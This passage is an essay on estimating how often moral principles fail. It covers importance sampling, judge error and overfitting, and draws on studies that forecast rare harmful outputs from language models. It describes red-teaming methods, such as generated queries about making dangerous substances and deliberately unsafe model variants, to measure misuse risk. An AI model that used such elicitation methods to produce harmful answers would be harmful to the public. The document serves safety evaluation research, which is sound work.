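People with inside knowledge can find failures that a stranger would miss. For example, a man's brother may know that something painful happened on the man's birthday, and could cause a painful scene by telling the whole office when to bring a cake. Whether failures look scattered depends on what the searcher knows, so a search by outsiders may greatly underestimate the failure rate that insiders could produce.

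Clustering may also help explain why results on OpenAI's difficult prompts sometimes got worse while the failure rate in ordinary use fell. A fixed set of prompts covers only some clusters of failures, so a new model can do worse on those clusters and better on everything else.

### Reweighting a search to recover p

If we know how much a search favours each kind of case, we can correct for it and estimate the natural rate from the searched cases. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Each case gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability under the search:

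weight = D(x) / S(x)

The estimate of p is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of cases in the sample. A failure that the search made 500 times as likely has a weight of 1/500.

Take the promise principle again, and suppose a researcher asks a judge about 1,000 cases, half of them with somebody in danger.

| | Somebody in danger | Nobody in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary promise decisions | 0.1% | 99.9% |
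| Share of the researcher's sample | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each case | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Cases judged | 500 | 500 |
| Failures found | 50 | 0 |

The principle fails in 50 of the 1,000 cases, so the rate under search is 5%. The reweighted estimate is

50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of the same size would have had a 90% chance of containing no failures at all.

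This method takes little effort, but its apparent precision depends heavily on the zero in the last column. If the judge had found a single failure among the cases without danger, the estimate would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points, making it 21 times as high. By the 3/n rule, 500 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate in that group is probably below 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate for the whole population. The researcher can trust her answer only if she has some other reason to think that the principle hardly ever fails when nobody is in danger. For a principle with scattered failures, her estimate would usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

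Importance sampling worked well for the humanoids. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 trials with it, and 510,000 without it, to estimate the rate of falls within a factor of three 95% of the time. They had defined the distribution of starting positions themselves, so they knew it exactly, and they could draw new positions with almost no effort. Their predictor had also been trained on clumsier humanoids, so it tended to overestimate the risk of a fall and was less likely to miss positions where one was possible.

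Nobody has defined the distribution of moral cases. To find the weight of the pond case, we would need to know how often people on their way to meet a friend pass a drowning child whom nobody else can save. The answer also depends on how much of the description we include, since each added detail, such as the pond or the coffee appointment, makes the case rarer. The probability under the search may be just as hard to find, because nobody can say how likely Thomson was to think of a surgeon. It is easier to find when a language model writes the cases, because the model assigns a probability to every text it produces, but we still don't know how probable the case is in ordinary life.

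Researchers could avoid part of this problem by weighting broad kinds of case. They might draw 100,000 promise decisions at random and have somebody record only whether anyone was in danger, which takes much less time than deciding what the person ought to have done. About 100 of the decisions would involve danger, enough to estimate the share to within about 20%. The judge would then have to read only a sample of each kind. The estimate of p would still depend heavily on that share. If danger were present in 1 decision in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same 50 failures would imply a natural rate of 5 in 10,000.

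### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries from 900

Importance sampling uses searched cases to estimate the natural rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did roughly the reverse in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using a small random sample of queries to a language model to forecast how bad the worst query would be in a much larger sample.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it is tiny. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each query in the small sample. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 query in n exceeds. They found that, for the riskiest queries,

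−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ a × log n + b

where a and b are constants. They estimated the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the sample and extended the line to larger values of n.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries produce a harmful answer at least once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 do so at least once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Making n ten times larger has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent shrinks to about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries, or once in 460 attempts, and to about 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, or once in 60. So even when 1,000 queries all look safe, their probabilities of producing a harmful answer can indicate a much higher risk among 100,000.

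In most of their tests on misuse, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their forecasts for the single worst query, including some based on only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of these forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. Underestimating risk is the worse error in a safety test, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest.

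The forecasts rely on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones and that people don't change their questions after seeing what works. The method can therefore forecast the result of drawing 90,000 cases and keeping the worst, but not the result of a search that revises its cases. Jones and colleagues point out that searches can also find behaviour too rare to come up in practice and can miss behaviour by covering the wrong cases.

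Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also suggests how the method could fail, since shallow measurements may not reveal a hot spring at the bottom.

Forecasts of rare failures from ordinary cases may be unreliable for moral principles. "Keep your promises" gives the same verdict on a case every time, so each case has no small probability of failure to measure. Researchers would need a graded score instead, such as a judge's rating of how wrong it would be to keep each promise. They could use the ten highest ratings among 900 ordinary promises to forecast the highest among 90,000. But those ten would probably involve missed birthdays and tired relatives, and it isn't obvious that the same trend extends to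 cases where keeping a promise means letting a child drown.

### Estimating very rare failures in AI models

Researchers have since found more efficient ways to estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to one particular query. In an earlier comparison by ARC, which used small language models and probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity. But the extrapolation methods can give an estimate even if nobody ever finds an example of the behaviour.

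In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made unsafe versions of a model, which gave harmful answers much more often, and reweighted those answers according to how likely the original model was to give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

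Pernice and Aranguri, also in 2026, blended the predictions of an unsafe version of a model with those of the original, Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions. As the blend got closer to the original, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in roughly a straight line, so they measured the rate where harmful answers were still common and extended the line to the original model. To test the method, they took queries that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts and used it to identify those that would produce at least one in 100,000. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts, and it did better than importance sampling. This tests whether the method can tell riskier queries from safer ones, and a method could pass while getting the actual rates wrong. Pernice and Aranguri also note that the straight line is an observation that may not hold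 elsewhere.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) covers much rarer outputs. With 8 million generated texts, its methods produced and studied some whose properties were estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. That estimate can't be checked by ordinary sampling, so it depends on the statistical theory behind it.

All of this work measures what models do, and the weights can be calculated from a model's own probabilities. One idea from it might still help with moral principles. Uesato, Angell, Pernice and their colleagues all learned about a reliable system by studying a less reliable but related one. Similarly, someone who wants to find the remaining failures of "keep your promises unless somebody's life is in danger" could start with the many failures of "keep your promises".

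I doubt this would work as well for moral principles as it did for the humanoids. A humanoid that improves with practice may still be weakest in the same awkward positions. But people usually add exceptions to a principle to remove the failures they already know about, so the remaining failures may look nothing like those.

### Measuring both rates for one principle

None of these studies measured both rates for a moral principle with a single judge, though another study may have. OpenAI measured both rates for unsafe answers, and Uesato and colleagues measured both for falls.

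A similar study of a principle could measure both rates on one set of random cases. Researchers would draw 30,000 decisions from ordinary life, and a judge would decide whether the principle fails in each one. The share of failures would be the estimate of p. A separate program, without access to the judge's verdicts, would then rate how likely the principle is to fail in each case. The researchers would divide the cases into batches of 10, take the highest-rated case from each batch, and count how many of those were failures. They would repeat this with batches of 100 and 1,000.

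If the rate climbed almost as fast as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the failures would have something in common that the program could recognise. If it stayed close to p, either the failures would be scattered or the program would be bad at spotting them. Testing a second program with different training might show which. The study would need a principle that fails more often than the invented rate for promise-keeping. One that fails in 1% of cases would provide about 300 failures.

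## Whether a counterexample found by search is the principle's error or the judge's

In a study like that one, researchers would count every disagreement between the principle and the judge as a failure of the principle, but in some of those cases the judge would be wrong. Searching for cases in which the two disagree has the same problem, because it turns up the judge's mistakes along with the principle's.

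### How many disagreements are real failures

Suppose a principle about promises fails in 1 case in 10,000, and a judge who can answer only "keep the promise" or "break it" is wrong in 2% of cases, whether or not the principle fails in them. In a million cases, the principle fails in 100, and the judge correctly disagrees with it in 98 of those. The judge also wrongly disagrees with it in 2% of the other 999,900 cases, or about 20,000. If a searcher collects every disagreement, only about 0.5% of them are real failures of the principle.

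The judge is right 98% of the time and the principle is right 99.99% of the time, so when they disagree, the judge is usually wrong. If the judge never made a mistake, keeping the worst of 10,000 random cases would produce a real failure in 63% of runs. But this judge would object to about 200 of the 10,000 cases, and a case picked at random from those would be a real failure about 0.5% of the time.

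Asking more judges helps a great deal if they make their mistakes independently. The table shows the results when a searcher goes through a million cases and keeps only those in which every judge objects to the principle's verdict.

| Judges who must all object | Real failures kept | Mistakes kept | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 96 | 400 | 19% |
| 3 | 94 | 8 | 92% |

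Each extra judge removes 98% of the remaining mistakes and only 2% of the real failures.

Searching where the principle is likely to fail also helps. In an earlier example, "keep your promises" failed in a tenth of the decisions where someone was in danger. If a searcher proposes only decisions involving danger, and a single judge is still wrong in 2% of them, about 84% of that judge's objections are correct.

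The improvement in the table disappears if the same cases mislead every judge. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 misleads every judge, the judges' other mistakes are independent, and each judge is still wrong in 2% of cases overall. In a million cases, all the judges then get about 1,000 wrong. When three judges object, they are right 8.6% of the time instead of 92%, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 9.1%.

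Searches probably make it more common for judges to share a mistake. A program that keeps revising a story until three judges object may find a real failure of the principle, but it may also find a description that confuses all three. Judges can share moral errors too. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, points out that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. Asking more people from a slave-owning society might only have made the wrong verdict look better supported.

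### Should the theory or the verdict give way?

Philosophers have argued about this most in the theory of knowledge. According to one theory, knowledge is true belief held for good reason. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, discuss a man called Paul Jones, whose wife Mary hasn't come home from work. He phones a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones is there after a car crash. That patient is another Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul has good reason to believe that his wife is in hospital, and she is, but most people say he doesn't know it. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. Most philosophers think they refute the theory.

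Weatherson judges a theory by four tests: how well it fits people's verdicts on cases, whether it has unacceptable general consequences, whether it uses concepts that matter elsewhere, and how simple it is. A theory that does worse than its rivals on the first test can still be the best overall. A counterexample also counts less against a theory if people's reaction to it is weak, if the case is obscure or fantastic, or if we can explain why people would get it wrong. People who called whales fish were mistaken, even though the word seemed to fit. Weatherson thinks it possible, though perhaps not likely, that we are making a similar mistake about Paul.

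He adds that moral philosophers already work more like this. Few of them reject utilitarianism as soon as they find one unpleasant implication, and he thinks people who study knowledge should be equally patient.

These tests could help a utilitarian who says the sheriff should hang the innocent man, because utilitarianism is simple and covers a great deal. They help less in defending "keep your promises" against the pond case. Simplicity protects a principle only when the alternatives are much more complicated, and "keep your promises unless somebody's life is in danger" is nearly as simple and fits people's verdicts better.

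Mizrahi argues in *Don’t Believe the Hype* that a counterexample proves only that either the theory is false or judging imaginary cases is a poor way to find out the truth. Mizrahi compares this to an argument against Copernicus. Opponents of Copernicus said that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift during the year, and nobody could see a shift. This proved only that either Copernicus or their assumption about the distance of the stars was wrong. The stars were much further away than they assumed, so the shift was too small for the naked eye. Mizrahi thinks that people who test theories against imaginary cases must first show that the method is reliable, as Galileo did for the telescope.

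It would be hard to check the judge's intuitions independently. Weatherson reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's argument that we can test a telescope by pointing it at distant mountains and then going to look at them, but have no comparable test for intuitions. Ernest Sosa, also a philosopher, replied that we can't check perception as a whole either. Weatherson finds this only partly convincing, because we can at least check sight against touch.

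Mizrahi is right that a counterexample depends on trusting a verdict, but a critic doesn't have to show that judgments about imaginary cases are generally reliable. A thermometer that is often off by five degrees can still show that boiling water is hotter than ice. Similarly, someone who rejects "keep your promises" because of the pond case only needs to be right about that case, even if they are wrong about many less clear-cut ones.

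Anyone who blames the judge for a counterexample must also explain the judge's error. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, accepts that people everywhere rely on the same mental shortcuts, which can produce the same wrong verdict each time someone repeats a thought experiment. But he argues that anyone who uses this to defend the old theory of knowledge should identify the shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces the verdict about Gettier cases, and explain why the word "know" still means what the theory says. He knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

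The first three demands apply equally to morality. Hare explains why people recoil from hanging an innocent man by identifying a shortcut, a horror of such killings that suits common cases, and showing how it could produce the verdict. But someone who relies on this explanation still needs evidence that the horror is the cause, because people might object for a different reason, such as thinking that the man has a right not to be killed.

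### Which verdicts deserve suspicion

Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, argues that philosophers should suspend judgment about the kinds of cases they typically use. He bases this on experiments, mostly with lay people, in which verdicts often varied between groups such as men and women, or changed when researchers altered the wording slightly. He tentatively suggests that this happens because philosophical cases separate properties that normally go together. For example, a well-supported true belief is normally not true by luck, but in some of these cases it is.

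Some moral counterexamples separate features that usually occur together. Killing a healthy visitor nearly always does more harm than good, but in the story of the transplant surgeon, it saves more lives than it takes. If people normally treat killing as a sign of net harm, their verdict on the surgeon may be unreliable.

In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Cappelen says that Machery also sees a case's unusualness as a source of error. Machery thinks philosophers can't avoid unusual cases, because competing theories often agree about ordinary ones. Cappelen replies that we can judge many unusual situations easily. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but if one is in a room and seven more orange elephants walk in, everyone can tell that there are eight. Machery answers that an elephant's colour has no bearing on how to add, but Cappelen points out that it does here, because the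 question is about orange elephants.

This is a good reply to the claim that rare cases are hard to judge because they are rare. Few people have passed a drowning child on the way to a coffee appointment, but hardly anyone would hesitate about what to do. The reply doesn't remove the worry about cases that separate properties which usually occur together, though. Counting orange elephants takes the same skill as counting grey ones, whereas judging the surgeon may require people to set aside a connection they have relied on all their lives.

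Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, looks for signs of bias instead of strangeness. He recommends relying on a large body of intuitions that fit together, not on any single one, and giving less weight to those that

- only some people share, or that flatter the judge's own culture
- favour behaviour that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce
- favour the judge personally

These rules don't always favour a principle over its counterexamples. Most people in rich countries find it plausible that they have no duty to make large sacrifices for strangers, and this belief saves them a lot of money. They gain nothing from the verdict that Bob should have given up his car to save the child, so Huemer's rule about self-interest favours the counterexample over the principle.

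The pond case also does fairly well. People might have evolved a special concern for children, but we can test for that by replacing the child with an adult, and the woman should still stop.

Huemer is most skeptical of principles of middling generality, such as a duty to keep promises, other things being equal. They are specific enough for culture and emotion to affect them, and general enough for people to overlook exceptions. He trusts some very abstract principles more, such as the rule that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

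### Verdicts that are firmer than any principle

The best reply to all these doubts is that we can be surer of some verdicts than of any principle that conflicts with them. A counterexample shows that the principle or the verdict is wrong, but one may be more likely to be wrong than the other.

Suppose that before hearing about the transplant surgeon, somebody is 90% sure that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. Considering the surgeon's case by itself, they are 99.9% sure that the surgeon must not operate. The principle and the verdict can't both be right. If the two levels of confidence were independent, the principle now has a chance of less than 1% of being true. If the person had been only 90% sure of the verdict as well, it would have a chance of about 47%. (These figures are invented.)

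Huemer cautions against being too confident in a principle to begin with, because people tend to test general claims against typical cases. For example, it sounds right that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Suppose two assassins, Lefty and Righty, shoot at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, and Righty's would have killed him a moment later. Lefty's shot caused the death, but the man would have died without it. People feel sure of the general claim because they haven't thought of a case like this, and it stops seeming plausible once they do.

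Nye argues the opposite in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015). He thinks that if we have made a principle completely clear and still find it the most plausible, we should not reject it merely because it conflicts with our reaction to a case. He imagines a slaveholder who is certain that it is permissible to enslave a particular man. Considering more cases may not help, because race influences the slaveholder's reaction to all of them. It may help more to ask directly whether skin colour and ancestry could make it permissible to enslave someone.

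The slaveholder shows that a firm verdict can be badly wrong, but his mistake suggests a way to test one. We can ask which feature of the case produces the verdict, and whether that feature still seems important when we state it plainly. "He has dark skin" fails this test, but "she would be killing a man who refused to give up his organs" and "a child will die if she keeps walking" pass it. This keeps what is most useful in Nye's method without requiring a complete set of principles before we can accept any verdict.

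### How reliable the judges are

The 2% error rate was invented, and the available evidence suggests that it is too low for difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues used three AI models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their overall agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. Kappa is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

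so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

To get a rough idea of what 70% agreement implies, suppose that the judges give yes-or-no answers and make independent mistakes at the same rate. Each judge is then wrong about 18% of the time. If the principle fails in 1 case in 10,000, less than 1% of the cases in which three such judges all object are real failures. Eight such judges would do about as well as three who are each wrong 2% of the time.

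This probably makes ordinary cases look worse than they are, because Zhang and colleagues generated these scenarios to be difficult. Much of the disagreement also came from different readings of the Spec. Such disagreement matters to anyone trying to find out what a document requires, but it doesn't show how often the models would be wrong about what a person ought to do.

Another way to test a judge is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) did this with 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It tested four models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones. Each model could blame the writer, the other party, everybody or nobody, or give no verdict.

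Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, such as the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when given the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example by writing about "the main person" instead of "I", altered 24.3%. If the point of view is irrelevant, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong wherever they differ, so at least 12% of the verdicts in this comparison were wrong. But it may not be completely irrelevant, because readers can reasonably treat someone's account of their own behaviour with more caution.

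How van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict mattered even more. When they moved the instructions, or had the model explain itself before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, the verdicts matched across arrangements only 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. This test used a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, so agreement on ordinary posts might be higher. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous dilemmas, especially those where nobody was to blame. That is some reassurance about a case like the pond, but a search that returns close calls will return the kind of cases these judges decide least consistently.

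A judge can pass a test with reordered options and still make the same mistake every time. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model by rewarding it for arguing well about moral dilemmas. Swapping the order of two options changed its choice in 14.3% of difficult dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it took the side of whoever was telling the story about as often as before.

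### Comparable figures for people

People disagree about cases too. Hawke and Schoonen report a survey of more than 2,000 people in 23 countries, in which between 70% and 90% of participants said Paul didn't know that his wife was in hospital. In another study, 85% said he only had the impression of knowing, but 63% said the same about somebody who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. If the majority is right in both cases, 15% of people were wrong about Paul and 37% about the clock. Hawke and Schoonen warn against treating the difference as an effect of wording, because the two people come by their true beliefs in different ways. These studies are about knowledge, and people may be more or less reliable when they judge cases about promises.

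Williamson writes that in recent experiments with proper controls, philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match those of lay people fairly well. This is evidence that philosophers haven't simply trained one another to give odd answers. It also means that they may share lay people's mistakes, so a panel of philosophers isn't a fully independent check on a panel of lay people.

Experts can also make mistakes when they write the standards for a test. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a collection of dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed what a good answer should include, and found that 44% of the lists broke the test's own rule that criteria should be general. After they rewrote the lists to follow the rule, AI models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points, so part of the models' apparently bad moral reasoning came from the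 lists. The 44% figure measures how well philosophers followed instructions for writing a marking scheme, not how often they are wrong about right and wrong.

Two people also checked a sample of AI answers for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, sorting each one by whom it blamed. They agreed on 66.1% of the answers (a kappa of 0.57) when choosing among the five possible verdicts, and on 88.7% when deciding only whether the answer blamed the writer. They were classifying the answers, not judging the dilemmas, but if people often disagree about which verdict an answer gives, some apparent moral disagreements will be disagreements about labels. A study of promises could reduce this problem by asking only whether the person should keep the promise.

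### Adding an exception for every case

If the judge is wrong about some of the cases a search returns, it is risky to revise the principle to fit all of them. Williamson compares this with *overfitting* in science. Suppose a scientist has ten measurements of how one quantity depends on another. There is always an equation with ten adjustable numbers whose curve passes exactly through all ten points, including any that are wrong. The curve will usually miss an eleventh measurement, and fitting that one too requires an equation with eleven adjustable numbers, which may look quite different. A simpler curve would miss most of the points by a little and a wrong one by a lot, which would give the scientist reason to suspect that measurement.

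Williamson thinks philosophers have often gone wrong in this way, adding a clause to a definition each time somebody produced a counterexample. Even if each verdict is probably right, a large collection of them probably contains an error. If 60 verdicts each have an independent 98% chance of being right, there is only about a 30% chance that all of them are. He calls a method *error-fragile*, a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, if a single mistake can do lasting damage. Rejecting a theory for good after one apparent counterexample is error-fragile, because nobody goes back to find the mistake.

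He still rejects the old theory of knowledge. In his view it already combines conditions that have little to do with one another, and he has several independent reasons for rejecting it, including how it behaves in simple mathematical models. Agreement between different methods is a better reason to reject a theory than a longer list of cases judged by the same method.

Adding exceptions can also make a moral principle worse in ordinary use. Suppose "keep your promises" fails in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary promise decisions. One judge, wrong in 2% of cases, objects to the principle in 200 cases, of which one is a real failure, and somebody writes an exception for each. An exception has to cover similar cases too, so suppose each applies to 1 ordinary decision in 100,000, with no overlap. The correct exception removes a tenth of the principle's failures, but the other 199 each make the principle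 wrong where it used to be right. Its failure rate rises to about 21 in 10,000.

The revised principle agrees with the judge in all 200 cases, so someone who tested it only on those cases would think it was perfect. It would also be far too long for anybody to remember. Drucker and Mahowald's definitions also kept getting longer after they had stopped getting more accurate.

Exceptions can still be worth adding if somebody checks the cases first. Suppose the searcher keeps only the ten cases that three independent judges have confirmed, and nine of them are real failures. With exceptions of the same size, the failure rate falls from 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000.

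### Checking a case before changing the principle

A search might return a case like this. A woman promised her neighbour that she would never sell a painting he gave her. He has since died and left no family. A collector offers her £10 million for the painting, and she would give all of it to a children's hospital. The principle requires her to keep the painting, but the judge says she should sell it. The principle may be wrong about this case, or the size of the offer may have led the judge to the wrong verdict.

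New judges should check the case. The searcher kept it because the first judge objected, so that objection can't also confirm that the principle failed. The new judges should be people or models likely to make different mistakes, such as judges from several countries, or a follower of Ross as well as a utilitarian. The researcher should mix the case with ordinary promises so that the judges don't know which cases are suspected failures. Their answers to the ordinary ones will also show how often they object without good reason.

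Asking each judge separately for their reasons can help show whether their agreement is a coincidence. Huemer describes a detective who interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two give the same number plate for the getaway car, and the other four each give a different one. The plate that two of them reported is probably correct, because two people would hardly ever make the same mistake by chance. Yes-or-no verdicts are much more likely to match by chance. If two judges both say, without prompting, that the promise lost its point when the neighbour died, their agreement is better evidence than two bare votes to sell. On Ross's reading of promises, their shared reason would also suggest that the principle no longer applies and so hasn't failed.

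The researcher can reword the case by describing it from another point of view, reordering the options, and removing remarks such as "everyone I've asked says I should sell". If the verdict changes, the case shouldn't count as evidence that the principle fails until somebody has worked out why.

A researcher can test the verdict with a less exotic version of the case. Suppose the neighbour gave her a teapot that she could sell for £200 to give to a food bank. If the judges still say that she should sell, the enormous sum didn't cause their verdict, and the case is probably evidence about ordinary promises to people who have died. If they now say that she should keep the teapot, the result is harder to interpret, because a children's hospital may really be a good enough reason to break a promise when £200 for a food bank is not. The researcher could then try sums in between, or replace the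 money with something equally valuable but less dazzling, such as a kidney for a stranger.

Gettier cases pass this test well. Paul's story could happen to anybody with a common surname, and most people still say he doesn't know where his wife is. The surgeon case is harder to replace with a more ordinary one, because any version has to keep the choice between killing one person and letting five die.

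Before adopting a revised principle, the researcher should compare it with the old one on a held-out natural sample, meaning ordinary cases that played no part in the revision. This takes less work than measuring p from scratch, because the judges need to read only the cases where the two versions' verdicts differ. In a sample of 30,000 promise decisions, the 200 exceptions would change about 60 verdicts. Nearly all of those changes would be for the worse, and new judges who didn't share the first judge's mistakes would soon notice.

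A natural sample can't test an exception to a principle if it contains no cases the exception covers. If only one person in history has ever promised a dying neighbour not to sell a painting worth £10 million, a sample of 30,000 ordinary promises will almost certainly contain no similar case, and the principle will appear equally good with or without the exception. Anyone who needs a criterion of rightness has to rely on the other checks.
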